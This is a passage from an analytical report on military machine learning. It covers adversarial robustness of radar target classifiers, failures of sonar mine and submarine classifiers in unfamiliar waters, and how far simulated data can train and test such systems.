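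The researchers compared this with randomised smoothing, an older defence that averages the classifier's answers over copies of the image with random noise added. The table gives accuracy under PGD. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest limit is 1.3 grey levels out of 255.

| Largest change per pixel | No defence | Randomised smoothing (weakest noise) | Vote over ten generated views |
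|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 44.0% | 59.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.002 | 7.1% | 11.5% | 94.2% |
| 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% |

The undefended classifier's accuracy collapses when each pixel changes by half as much as in the linear example. Adding weak noise as a defense hardly helps. With ten times as much noise, the attack no longer lowers accuracy, but only because accuracy is already about 20% without it.

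Brignac and colleagues also simulated attacks that respect radar physics by adding a few bright points to the vehicle instead of a faint pattern everywhere. In one of these, three points cut accuracy without the defence to 30.5%, and the vote over ten views restored it to 85.6%. This kind of attack is closer to something that could exist on a real vehicle, and the defence lost the most accuracy against it.

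The researchers describe 500 test images, but most of the percentages are not multiples of 0.2, as they would be with that total. They fit 550 images for the defended classifier and 495 for the undefended one under attack, perhaps because the second count left out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If so, the undefended scores in the middle rows are slightly too high, but the score of zero is unaffected.

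Scores above 94% under attack deserve more suspicion. Brignac and colleagues describe perturbing an image before passing it to the view generator. An attacker who knows about the generator would look for changes that survive it, and the table has no results for such an attack. Croce and Hein, and later Nasr and colleagues, defeated many defences with stronger or better-adapted attacks. Because the generator has learned to draw the vehicles in its training data, it might also redraw a new type as a familiar one, and the vote would then give a wrong answer with high confidence.

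Adversarial training has a longer record, but the computing it requires is a problem for a radar satellite or a small drone. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks on MSTAR and a set of ship images against PGD with a limit of 8/255, about six times the change that reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero above. They then removed the parts of each network that contributed least to its robustness relative to the computing they required, and implemented the result on a programmable chip. The networks became up to 18 times smaller and ran up to 68 times faster than on an ordinary processor, while robustness stayed within a tolerance that the user sets in advance. A hardened classifier can therefore fit on a small platform, but the study measured robustness only as accuracy against PGD, so it does not show how the compressed networks would perform against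 other kinds of attack.

MSTAR is a doubtful basis for research on these attacks and defences. According to *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, some recognition methods classify its images well even when the vehicle is hidden, which suggests that they use the background to identify it. Such a classifier may be easy to attack for reasons unrelated to vehicles, and a defence that works on it may protect its use of the background rather than its ability to recognise vehicles. Researchers are working on alternatives, for instance with scale models on a turntable.

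### Snow, new airports and new angles

Ordinary changes in conditions can do comparable damage without an adversary. Pulella and colleagues collected 60 satellite images of five airports, taken between 2015 and 2019, in which analysts had marked 1,614 aircraft of four types. They first trained and tested classifiers on a random mixture of all conditions. Then they left each condition out of training in turn and tested the classifiers on it. The table shows the share of aircraft of the most common type that two networks found.

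| Test images | Small network | InceptionV3, a standard larger network |
|---|---|---|
| One airport, same mixture as in training | 100% | 98.9% |
| One airport, radar angles missing from training | 44.6% | 66.2% |
| One airport, winter images only | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| Five airports, same mixture as in training | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| An airport missing from training | 71.6% | 85.3% |

The test sets for the held-back conditions each had fewer than a hundred aircraft, and the winter set came from two satellite images, so the exact percentages would surely change with more data. In a harder test with all four aircraft types, the larger network improved at the unfamiliar angles, but that test contained only one aircraft of one type and three of another. The drop for the common type, however, appears in both networks and is too large to attribute to chance.

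Someone looking only at overall accuracy could miss the problem. In winter, InceptionV3 labelled 95.7% of image squares correctly but missed nearly half of the aircraft. Its accuracy stayed high because squares without the aircraft outnumbered those with it by about nine to one. Its flags were still right 96% of the time, so an analyst who checked only the flagged squares would not have noticed the problem either.

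The researchers suggest two causes. Snow is about as bright on radar as an aircraft's tail and fuselage, so the outline disappears into the background. The networks may also have learned shortcuts. Aircraft tend to return to the same parking positions, so a classifier that recognises the position scores well until it is tested on a different airport. Pulella and colleagues advise narrowing the task to fixed aircraft types, known airports and controlled radar angles. They also suggest adding simulated images to the training data, the subject of another STO group, SET-288.

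That advice is sensible for watching a known airfield in peacetime, but it helps much less in a war, when aircraft disperse to roads and small strips so that nobody knows where to look.

### Are the attacks overrated?

One can argue that a force worried about adversarial examples has its priorities wrong. For a century, armies have hidden vehicles under nets and put out dummy tanks. These methods don't depend on the weights of a particular network, and an army can check the result by flying a radar over it. An attacker who tunes an arrangement against a classifier has to guess at the model, cannot easily find out whether the trick works, and may lose the benefit as soon as the opponent updates the software. Since snow alone can hide half the aircraft from a classifier, there seems to be little reason to make the effort.

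Alhajjar disagrees, arguing that a military system faces an enemy with "the time, energy, and ability" to develop such attacks, even if civilians might hope they will stay rare. Armed forces also want to send AI-equipped machines into enemy-held areas to spare their own soldiers, and the opponent has the most control there over what the sensors detect. His examples are weaker than his reasoning because none involves radar and they come mostly from cameras and games, such as a school bus labelled as an ostrich or tape that sends a car into the wrong lane.

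Still, adaptation weakens the contrast between adversarial examples and camouflage. An army that notices which of its vehicles get hit is running a slow and bloody black-box search, even if it knows nothing about gradients. Once it keeps the decoys that work and discards the rest, it is producing adversarial examples. The low price of decoys is therefore a reason to test classifiers against decoys that an opponent has had time to improve, which neither a pixel-based attack nor a test in snow really does.

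Alhajjar wants to keep people involved as one safeguard, since they can recognise an attack and correct the system. This works for a road sign with stickers on it, but most people cannot read a radar image. They would need a second source, such as a drone's camera, and enough time to use it.

On present evidence, the sceptics are right that fixing ordinary failures should come before defending against adversaries. A classifier that misses half the aircraft in winter is not ready for use, whatever its score under PGD, and physical attacks on radar recognition exist only in simulation. Adversarial tests are still worth running, because digital ones need no flying hours and expose classifiers that base their decisions on very little evidence. DARPA has run two programmes on the subject, GARD and SABER. The priorities would change if a published flight test showed an ordinary crew, without knowledge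 of the model, repeatedly fooling a radar classifier.

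## Why does a sonar classifier trained in one sea fail in another?

A sonar classifier fails in a new sea when the images there differ from its training images in ways that matter for recognising a mine. CMRE, the STO's laboratory, tested three small networks in five areas that had supplied none of their training data. The networks did fairly well in four areas, all in the Mediterranean, and much worse in the fifth, off the Belgian coast.

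Outsiders can follow the problem more easily in mine hunting than in most of NATO's research, because CMRE has used the same sonar in many places. Navies care about mines because they are cheap and do great damage. According to CMRE's *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare*, a mine worth a few tens of thousands of dollars took the $2 billion warship USS Princeton out of the 1991 Gulf War, and Russia and Ukraine have both laid mines in the Black Sea.

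### From survey to report

Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22*, describe how CMRE hunted dummy mines off Portugal in September 2022 with two underwater robots. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Planning software lays out the tracks, allowing for the strip directly below the robot that its sideways-looking sonar cannot see. A torpedo-shaped robot called MUSCLE follows them.
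2. MUSCLE's computer turns the echoes into a synthetic aperture sonar image, much as a radar satellite does.
3. A detector searches the image for a bright patch with a dark patch behind it, because an object standing on the seabed reflects sound and casts an acoustic shadow.
4. A classifier scores each detection as a mine or something harmless. Other software can merge repeated sightings of one object into a single contact.
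5. A second robot, BIONDo, which two people can carry, inspects suspicious contacts with an acoustic camera that has a range of at most 15 metres.
6. Software writes a report that people can read and adds a map of the remaining risk.

*Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems* explains that modern systems usually finish the first four steps for a whole area before identifying the contacts. Every false alarm therefore adds a contact to the second robot's list.

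Suppose a survey produces 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are mines, and the classifier flags all 10. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 objects, one in three flagged contacts is a mine. In a sea with more mine-like rocks, the same classifier might wrongly flag 20%, or about 198 objects, and only about one in 21 flagged contacts would be a mine. At half an hour per inspection, BIONDo's work would grow from 15 hours to more than four days. The crew could shorten the list by requiring a higher score, but they might then miss some of the mines.

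### What a new sea does to the image

Combining echoes properly is harder for a sonar robot than for a radar satellite, because currents and waves push the robot about, while a satellite follows a smooth orbit. The software needs the sonar's distance from each point on the seabed to within a fraction of a wavelength. At 100 kilohertz, the wavelength in seawater is about 1.5 centimetres. An error of 2 millimetres in the robot's position can change the round trip by 4 millimetres, about a quarter of a wavelength, and echoes that should reinforce each other then partly cancel.

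Shadows also vary from place to place. On a flat seabed, an object of height *h* at a horizontal distance *x* from a sonar at height *a* casts a shadow of length

*L* = *hx*/(*a* − *h*).

When the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, a mine half a metre high casts a shadow about 2.6 metres long at a distance of 50 metres and 5.3 metres long at 100. Slopes and ripples in the seabed also change the shadow, so the classifier has to recognise the same mine from many shadows.

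| What changes | Effect on the image | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Soft mud | The mine sinks in, so its bright patch and shadow shrink | Missed mines |
| Sand ripples | Bright ridges and dark troughs hide the mine's own pattern | Missed mines, depending on the viewing direction |
| Rocks and debris | Many harmless objects have a bright patch and a shadow | False alarms |
| Strong currents | Objects blur and shadows lose their edges | Missed mines and false alarms |
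| A different sonar | Resolution and texture change | Scores that no longer mean the same thing |

*A wavelet shrinkage approach to detect candidate point scatterers*, by the Norwegian researchers Geilhufe, Olson and colleagues, lists similar causes of poor images, including unstable vehicles and inaccurate navigation. Classifiers also usually fail without warning because, according to *Imaging sonar performance estimation*, most recognition algorithms cannot assess their own performance or indicate when people should stop trusting their results.

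### Eight trials for training, five for testing

*Exploiting phase information in synthetic aperture sonar images for target classification* (2018) reports the most informative public test. David Williams, then at CMRE, trained three networks on images from eight sea trials and tested them on five others. Each network had about 10,000 adjustable weights, which is very few for image recognition.

The table lists each network's AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen target higher than a randomly chosen harmless contact. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

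| Test area | Targets | Harmless contacts | Harmless contacts per km² | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonassola, Italy | 375 | 77,222 | 1,985 | 0.857 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| Ostend, Belgium | 52 | 46,832 | 2,072 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.778 |
| Cartagena, Spain | 357 | 43,847 | 790 | 0.807 | 0.944 | 0.917 |
| Hyères, France | 71 | 23,366 | 533 | 0.835 | 0.954 | 0.920 |
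| Patras, Greece | 72 | 4,058 | 209 | 0.862 | 0.936 | 0.886 |

All three networks did worst off Ostend. Williams's hypothesis is that very strong currents were responsible. The robot could rarely keep to a straight line, and the images were often blurred, with poorly defined shadows. In the examples he examined, the part of the image where a shadow should fall had a consistent influence on the scores, which supports his explanation. The amount of clutter is an unlikely alternative, since Bonassola had nearly as many harmless contacts per square kilometre and the networks had no particular difficulty there.

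If the scores of targets and harmless contacts both follow bell curves of the same width, and the classifier must find 90% of the targets, a fall in AUC from 0.94 to 0.84 would raise the share of harmless contacts it wrongly flags from about 18% to about 45%. The number of false alarms also depends on how many harmless contacts the area contains. At a false-alarm rate of 2% in both places, a robot would raise about 41 false alarms per square kilometre off Ostend and four off Patras.

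Results from one new area also poorly predicted how much the choice of network would matter in another. Network A was only slightly worse than network C at Patras, but the gap was seven times as large off Ostend. Combining all three networks did not help off Ostend either, where the combination scored 0.773, well below network B alone.

These scores come from an experiment, not from CMRE's working classifier. Williams used only the phase of the echoes, which most researchers discard, to find out whether it contained useful information. He gives no score for the seas used in training, so readers can compare the five new areas only with each other. Dummy targets may also be easier to recognise than real mines. A cylinder in one of his pictures still has its deployment chains attached, and a network could learn to use the chains as a clue.

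### Small networks, new targets and new sonars

Good training images are scarce at sea. *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gerg and Williams, 2018) describes the task as "data starved", with few objects of interest on a lot of harmless seabed. Many researchers work around this by taking a large network trained on photographs and adapting it to sonar. CMRE instead designed much smaller networks for sonar and trained them from scratch on MUSCLE's images, according to *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* (Dugelay, Williams and colleagues, 2019).

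A small network has less room to memorise accidental features of one seabed, and it can run on a robot's limited computer. Small size alone was clearly not enough off Ostend, however. Williams later reported in *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021) that such networks matched or beat a human expert on images from varied environments, with a thousand to a million times fewer weights than researchers had traditionally used. The article's abstract claims "strong generalization ability" but gives no results for individual seas.

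Engineers can also use transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task becomes the starting point for a related one. While still at CMRE, Williams adapted mine classifiers to sonars with other frequencies and resolutions, and to unexploded shells and bombs (*Transfer Learning with SAS-Image Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Underwater Target Classification*, 2019). With little data for the new task, this worked better than training from scratch. SERDP-ESTCP, a US environmental research programme, paid for work on the subject because old munitions contaminate American waters. Its follow-on project stopped after a year when the lead scientist changed employer. The project later resumed, and SERDP-ESTCP expected it to finish in 2026.

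Williams did the more detailed transfer study after moving to Penn State University, so it is not a CMRE result. *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data* (Williams, 2023) used two high-frequency sonars and a network with only 2,169 weights. Williams first trained the network to find objects of three shapes, then refined it to find rectangular blocks.

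With about 1,200 examples of the blocks, refining the old network and training a new one gave similar results, though refining was faster. With only 50 examples, refining was clearly better, and it took 300 small batches of images. The same was true when moving to the second sonar. When both the target and the sonar were new, it was better to train the network first on images of the new target from the old sonar, if they existed.

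This is encouraging for a navy that meets a new type of mine and has only a few dozen images of it. It is weaker evidence about new seas, because the study varied targets and sonars but did not reserve any locations for testing. People also labelled the objects by looking at the sonar images, so when they mislabelled an object, a network that classified it correctly was marked wrong. Williams leaves open how many examples a refinement needs and how similar two sonars must be.

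Refining the network can also erase its ability to recognize the shapes it learned earlier. When Williams trained it on both the old shapes and the blocks, it kept its performance on the old shapes, but it unlearned them completely when he labeled them as clutter. In the experiment with 50 blocks on the original sonar, he left the old shapes out of the additional training and reported results only for the blocks. A navy that copied this procedure would have to check whether its classifier could still find the older mines.

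### Adapting during the mission

MUSCLE's computer can estimate how reliable its results are while it is still at sea. During the 2022 trials, it ran networks that scored image quality as well as the object. Ignoring contacts from poor images removed about 20% of the false alarms and slightly reduced the number of correct classifications. In the example with 198 false alarms, that would leave about 158. The filter is risky on its own because it can discard a real mine that appears in a blurred image. It makes sense only if the robot goes back to the blurred areas or the report marks them as unsearched.

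In one comparison from the same trials, the usual detector found only 28% of the targets, so most never reached the classifier. A good AUC for the classifier is of limited use when the detector misses that many. A newer method that searches the full image with eight classification networks found 56%, but MUSCLE's processor could not run it alongside the sonar software, so the scientists ran it afterwards. Pailhas and colleagues give neither the number of targets nor the false alarms for this comparison, which makes the improvement hard to judge.

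CMRE's detector, called Mondrian, compares the brightness of patches in the image with thresholds. *Through-the-sensor performance estimation of the Mondrian detection algorithm in sonar imagery* describes how to estimate its performance from the sonar data. The software uses the distance from the sonar, the similarity of successive echoes, and the texture of the seabed, such as flat sand or ripples. Such estimates are used to make the risk maps, which show the probability that the search would have missed a mine at each spot.

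If two passes over a spot have detection probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the remaining risk is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If ripples reduce detection to 60% when the robot scans across them, a single pass has a 40% risk of missing a mine. A second pass in the same direction may not cut that risk to 16%, as an independent pass would, because the same shadow may hide the mine again. A second pass from an angle with 90% detection would bring the risk closer to 4%.

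CMRE's method also estimates how uncertain each value is, and one version of the map adds this uncertainty to the risk. A spot with an estimated risk of 10% and an uncertainty of 15 points would then look slightly worse than one with a risk of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 points. This makes sense because a low estimate on an unfamiliar seabed is unreliable.

The robot can use the map to change its route. In a simulation built on data from a 2018 exercise, Dugelay and colleagues show it discovering ripples and turning its tracks to follow the ridges, which gives images with fewer shadows. UDT's *An effective survey methodology for SLOC and CUI using through-the-sensor performance estimation* (2025) announced a conference talk on using such estimates to help operators and to steer robots.

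The maps are also vulnerable to distribution shift, because the link between seabed texture and missed mines comes from reference data. If that data lacks a kind of seabed, the software could be wrong there about both the mines and the risk of missing them. Pailhas and colleagues ran the maps on board in 2022, but they do not compare the predicted risk with the targets that MUSCLE missed, which would be the most useful comparison to publish.

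### Taking a submarine classifier into new water

Submarine hunters use lower frequencies, which travel much further. Their sonar sends out a pulse and receives echoes from several kilometres away, but these echoes don't give a detailed picture of the object. One echo may arrive directly, another after bouncing off the surface and a third after bouncing off the bottom. The water depth, the sediment and how the speed of sound varies with depth all affect this pattern, so the same submarine can produce different echoes in different places.

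*Evaluation of a Machine Learning Approach for Underwater Target Classification* (2024), by Kuijf, van Heteren and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO, compares ways of moving a classifier to a new environment. The researchers simulated 80 environments by combining four sound-speed profiles, four sediments and a range of depths. In each, air-filled steel spheres 10 metres across represented submarines, and solid granite spheres represented rocks. The researchers then held out one profile, sediment or depth at a time. The table gives the AUC of their best type of network.

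| New environment | No local data | Trained elsewhere, then refined locally | Trained only locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water, uniform sound speed | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Shallow water, winter profile | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shallow water, summer profile | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Deep water | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Very coarse sand | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Depth of 50 metres | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
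| Depth of 1,500 metres | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Local data usually helped a great deal, but the last row is an exception. At 1,500 metres the network did best with no local data, probably because its training included depths of 1,000 and 2,000 metres, where the echoes were similar. Refining can even make a good classifier slightly worse. Kuijf and colleagues conclude that classifiers do not generalise to unseen environments, which seems too sweeping. Performance seems to depend on whether the new place lies within the range of conditions in the training data, rather than on whether it is new.

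The researchers call the refined version "few-shot", but its training used up to 720 simulated objects from each environment, half of them targets. A navy could not collect 360 labelled echoes from a rival's submarine within a week of arriving in new waters. Kuijf and colleagues propose simulating the echoes for the local conditions instead, but the difficulty is then making the simulation realistic enough. Blanford and Williams study that problem for mine-hunting sonar in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*.

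The simulation also made the task easier by always placing the granite spheres one metre from the bottom, while the steel ones could be at any depth. The network may therefore have learned partly to recognise height above the seabed, a clue that would fail against a submarine resting on the bottom.

CMRE has worked on the problem with real data. *Automatic Object Classification for Low-Frequency Active Sonar using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Stinco, Tesei and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on measured echoes. *Unsupervised active sonar contact classification through anomaly detection* (Stinco, Tesei and LePage, 2023) describes software meant to work without submarine examples. It learns what ordinary clutter sounds like in the area and flags echoes that do not fit.

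This suits shallow water, where conditions change quickly and small robots cannot manoeuvre well enough to follow a contact for long. The software can update its model of the clutter during the mission. But an unusual echo may not be a submarine, and a submarine that was present during the first survey could be included in the model as normal clutter.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

CMRE's recent trials have added data and new kinds of sensor, but hardly any public measurements. In 2025 it organised SEPIEX25, a sea trial with 23 outside participants from seven countries, to collect images for recognising mines with new sonar technologies. It is also developing a common NATO format for sonar data, which would make it easier for allies to pool such images.

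Sonar aimed at the seabed will miss floating mines, so CMRE has used drones to find them. At exercises off Portugal in September 2025, a CMRE drone with onboard recognition software detected and classified floating mines, according to CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*. The following month, at an event in Istanbul, a drone found, tracked and reported drifting mines on its own. Success in two places is a small sample, because conditions also vary for a drone's cameras, for example with glare and breaking waves.

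CMRE's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies for Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare* reports that the Italian Navy provided a submarine for a detection trial called COLD 25. CMRE also sent a network of uncrewed vehicles to the Baltic in June 2025 and, for Canada, studied neural networks that classify sonar contacts, with a focus on the Arctic. Its public accounts include no detection or false-alarm rates for any of this work.

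CMRE announced that its research ship *Alliance* left La Spezia on 6 June 2026 for tests in the Arctic. Naval Today's *NATO kicks off TFX-Arctic to test uncrewed systems in High North* (2026) reports that the tests will continue into 2027, with CMRE as technical lead. Cold water, ice and unfamiliar seabeds would make this a good test of classifiers trained further south, if CMRE publishes how the classifiers perform.

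### Does adaptation make a system harder to certify?

A system that adapts at sea is harder to certify, and how much harder depends on what it changes. Retraining the network during a mission is the most troubling case. De Marchi and colleagues already considered models that keep learning the hardest to hold accountable. In mine hunting, the training data would also be skewed. BIONDo inspects only contacts that the classifier has flagged, so a network that learns from these inspections is corrected many times for false alarms, such as rocks, but never for missed mines. It could come to flag fewer and fewer objects, including mines, while every number the crew can see improves.

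To detect this, the crew needs dummy targets in known positions. The classifier must find 29 out of 29 independent dummies for the crew to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least nine in ten, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If it misses one, the crew needs more dummies. The Ostend test set contained only 52 targets. Laying 29 or more dummies before every mission is hardly practical, and they would represent only the types of mine the navy chose to copy.

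Recorded images reduce the work of testing a retrained network. Engineers can run it on old images from many seas in a few hours, as long as they have kept those images out of its training. They could refine the network between missions, test it on the old images and a few local dummies, and then leave it unchanged until the next update. The network would adapt more slowly, but the crew would know which version they were using.

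Changing the route looks safer because it leaves the network alone, but recorded data are less useful for testing it. A robot that decides to turn collects images that the earlier survey never took, so engineers need a simulator or more time at sea. CMRE's *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers* (2026) describes a demonstration simulator for the Italian Navy that is meant to support the testing, verification and validation of underwater robots. A simulator can show that a robot turns when it should and still covers the whole area, but only a sea trial can confirm that mines are easier to recognise in the new images.

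On present evidence, a navy would do best to let robots adapt their routes and report where they searched poorly, while keeping the classifier fixed during the mission. If the risk map works, the crew can see which parts of the North Sea they have not yet cleared, but this approach does not make a classifier trained in the Mediterranean reliable there. Pailhas and colleagues list adaptive recognition among the advances of the 2022 trials, but their results come from networks trained beforehand, and they describe no retraining at sea. A classifier that retrains itself during a mission therefore still lacks a public test at sea.

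## How far can simulated data train and test military machine learning?

Simulated data can replace part of the measured data that a military classifier needs for training, and in one radar study it replaced more than half. It is much less useful for showing that the classifier works. In the experiments with the best results, the simulated vehicles closely matched those in the test images, down to the position of the hatches, and an army is unlikely to have such a close copy of a rival's newest launcher.

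Researchers use simulation because measured military data are scarce. A simulator can show a vehicle from every angle, and the labels are correct because an engineer chose which vehicle to simulate.

A simulator can be good enough to train a classifier but unfit to test it. If engineers train a classifier on flawed simulated images and test it on measured ones, the flaws lower its score and the engineers notice. If they also test it on simulated images, the flaws can raise the score, and they may not discover the problem until the classifier is in service.

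### Calculating what a sensor would record

A physics-based radar simulator calculates how a pulse would bounce off the surfaces of a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle. An exact calculation would take too long for something the size of a tank, so engineers use approximations that treat the waves roughly as rays. Other software then forms an image from the calculated echoes, as it would from measured ones.

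*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes an unusually careful American example. SAMPLE pairs measured images from MSTAR, a 1990s collection of vehicle images, with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles. Its makers repaired old computer models of the vehicles and moved doors, hatches and equipment until the models matched photographs taken during the original flights. This manual work took a long time. The radar's wavelength was only about 3 centimetres, so even a small misplaced hatch could change the image.

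The simulated ground is flat and empty, and the simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt. Only part of the data is public. The rest is reserved for US government agencies and their contractors, so an allied laboratory may have to work with only the public part.

NATO's own group on learning methods for radar, SET-288, brought together 11 countries and three shared data sets. It combined machine learning with compressive sensing, a way to form an image from fewer measurements than usual. If *x* is the scene and *A* describes how the radar observes it, the measurements are

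*y* = *Ax* + noise.

With too few measurements, many scenes fit *y*, and the software picks one with only a few bright points. Engineers can also use the same equation to simulate measurements of an invented scene. If they use the same *A* to simulate the measurements and to form the image, errors in *A* cancel out and the method looks better than it is.

NATO's *Integrating Compressive Sensing and Machine Learning Techniques for Radar Applications*, a proposal for an exploratory team in 2019, was probably the forerunner of SET-288, which has almost the same title. It cites the need to detect small targets against complex backgrounds and to track closely spaced ones. Shared data sets let 11 countries compare their methods fairly, but a method that performs best on three data sets may be outperformed on a fourth.

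Infrared cameras need a different kind of simulation because they record heat. A surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates power in proportion to

*εT*⁴,

where *ε*, the emissivity, depends on the material. Near 300 kelvin, about 27 °C, an error of one degree changes the radiated power by 1.3%. A 5% error in the emissivity of a tank's paint therefore matters about as much as a temperature error of nearly four degrees, leaving aside the heat that the paint reflects. The temperature in turn depends on sun, wind and how long the engine has been running. An STO group, MSG-181, drew up best-practice recommendations for physics-based simulation of infrared and optical sensors in decision support. The intended decision matters a great deal here, because a simulation that is accurate enough to compare two cameras may be too crude to train a classifier that looks for a warm exhaust.

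Another group, SCI-326, studied AI for receivers that identify radars by their signals. It had to generate its own data because no suitable dataset existed. These receivers pick up pulses from many radars at once and must sort them by source. The correct sorting is often unknown for field recordings, but simulated data can be labelled with the radar that sent each pulse. However, a simulator can include only radar modes that someone has already observed or guessed, and a sensible opponent keeps some modes hidden until wartime.

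Generative models, which SET-283 also studied for radar, learn from existing images how to produce new ones. They do not require modelling the physics and are fast once trained. Blanford and Williams point out that these models cannot add information that was missing from the original data. A model trained only on images of a launcher's left side has to invent the right side, and the result may look convincing.

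### Learning the simulator instead of the target

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) explain that models trained in the ordinary way on simulated radar images generalise poorly to measured ones, because the simulated images represent reality imperfectly. In *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues express similar doubts about infrared images of ships. A sonar experiment with lobster traps suggests one way this poor generalisation happens.

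In *Utility of modeling and simulation in data-starved scenarios for underwater machine learning*, Park, Williams and colleagues chose lobster traps because their sonar recordings contained many of them. They simulated the traps, adding noise, errors in the sonar's motion and dents of up to 2 centimetres in the wire. They trained networks to distinguish traps from other objects on the seabed. Each training set had 400 traps, ranging from all simulated to all measured. For comparison, they trained networks on the measured traps alone.

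Simulated traps helped only small networks, and generally only when there were four measured traps or none. Simulated traps usually made larger networks perform worse, though even the largest network had only 3,941 weights.

The design of the training sets may explain part of this. All the other objects were measured, so when the traps were all simulated, a network could get a perfect training score just by recognising the simulator's style. It would then tend to reject real traps, because they look measured. Larger networks are better at picking up such fine differences, which would explain why the simulated traps harmed their performance more. Park and colleagues say only that imperfect simulation harms larger networks more. Engineers could test this explanation by simulating some of the harmless objects as well.

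The comparison also favoured measured data. About 85% of the measured traps came from one of the four collection sites, and the researchers did not separate the sites when they split the traps into training and test sets, so most of the measured training traps probably came from the same seabed as the test traps. A navy going to a new sea would not have that advantage, so simulation could help it more than these results suggest.

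### Making the two kinds of image more alike

Domain adaptation is the general name for methods that help a model trained on one kind of data work on another. Engineers can change the images, the network or the order of training:

| Method | What engineers do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing | A generative model gives simulated images the look of measured ones | It alters details that identify the vehicle |
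| Filtering | They discard what the simulator gets wrong, such as the background | Useful detail disappears too |
| Feature alignment | They penalise the network if a second network can tell from its internal features which images are simulated | Simulated trucks line up with measured launchers |
| Refinement | They train on simulated images first and measured ones afterwards | It needs labelled measured images |
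| Randomisation | They vary the simulator's settings widely, so that reality resembles one more variation | The variations include only effects that someone programmed |

A standard result in learning theory explains why alignment can fail. Roughly,

error on measured images ≤ error on simulated images + *d* + *λ*,

where *d* is the difference between the two kinds of image as far as the network can detect it, and *λ* is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type could achieve on both. Aligning the features reduces *d*. It does nothing about *λ*, which is large if the simulated truck and the measured launcher really do look the same to the network. Engineers cannot calculate *λ* without labels for some measured images, and those are what they lack.

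Researchers can also use trained networks to find which parts of simulated images need improving. Park and colleagues trained networks to tell measured traps from simulated ones, then masked parts of the images. Hiding the background made the task somewhat harder, but hiding the trap had a larger effect, so the simulated traps needed more work than the simulated seabed. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) applies a similar idea to infrared images of vehicles. It uses explanation methods to find the image features that contributed most to a detector's decisions, then changes the synthetic images accordingly. The method doesn't require access to the detector's inner workings, so a customer could try it on a commercial product.

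### The best results had the closest match

The makers of SAMPLE trained a standard network on measured images, and it identified the ten vehicle types almost perfectly in other measured images taken from a similar angle. The same kind of network trained only on simulated images did far worse. When they plotted the features that the first network used, the points for measured and simulated images of the same vehicle were mostly next to each other but did not quite overlap.

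In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), Inkawhich and colleagues later reached over 95% accuracy on SAMPLE's measured images after training only on simulated ones. They varied the training images, changed the network and its loss function, and combined several networks. The result is strong evidence that a classifier can work despite the remaining differences between the simulated and measured images, but weak evidence about vehicles in the field. SAMPLE's makers had adjusted each computer model to match one particular vehicle, identified by its serial number, and a vehicle no longer matches its model if the crew leaves a different hatch open or straps a fuel drum to the side.

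*Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, by Raeker, Hill and colleagues, gives an idea of how much the match matters. They used five vehicle types and tested their networks on MSTAR images taken at about 15 degrees elevation, after removing those images from SAMPLE. The remaining SAMPLE images were mostly from 16 or 17 degrees.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated SAMPLE images only | 64.4% |
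| About 45 measured images only | 77.2% |
| Simulated images first, then the 45 measured ones | 90.6% |

The first row is more than 30 points below the result of Inkawhich and colleagues. The angle cannot explain the whole gap, because Raeker and colleagues also used a simpler training method. The last row is the most useful for a force with few images, because a short series of flights could collect 45 images, and adding simulated images cut errors by more than half compared with using measured images alone.

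The claim that simulation reduces the need for measured data by over half comes from another experiment with ten vehicle types in the same study. The researchers simulated every vehicle at exactly 15 degrees and at each degree of the compass. After training on these images, a network needed only 10% of the measured training set to do as well as a network trained on 20% of it without simulation. The benefit was much smaller when there were plenty of measured images.

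The simulator had an advantage here over the measured training data, which came from about 17 degrees, while the test images came from 15. Part of the saving may therefore come from filling in a missing angle. That is a legitimate use of a simulator, perhaps the best one, but engineers have to know which angle is missing. Raeker and colleagues also acknowledge that the measured training and test images showed the same physical vehicles.

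Simulated radar images of five vehicle types helped only slightly when the networks were tested on five other types. The networks had apparently learned about particular vehicles rather than about radar images in general. An air force that wants to recognise a new launcher therefore needs a good computer model of that launcher rather than a large library of simulated tanks.

The order of training may be one reason the radar results look better than the lobster-trap results. Raeker and colleagues trained on measured images last, so the network could unlearn some errors it had learned from the simulated ones, while Park and colleagues mixed simulated and measured images. The two studies also differ in sensor, target and quality of simulation, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

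### How faithful does a simulated image have to be?

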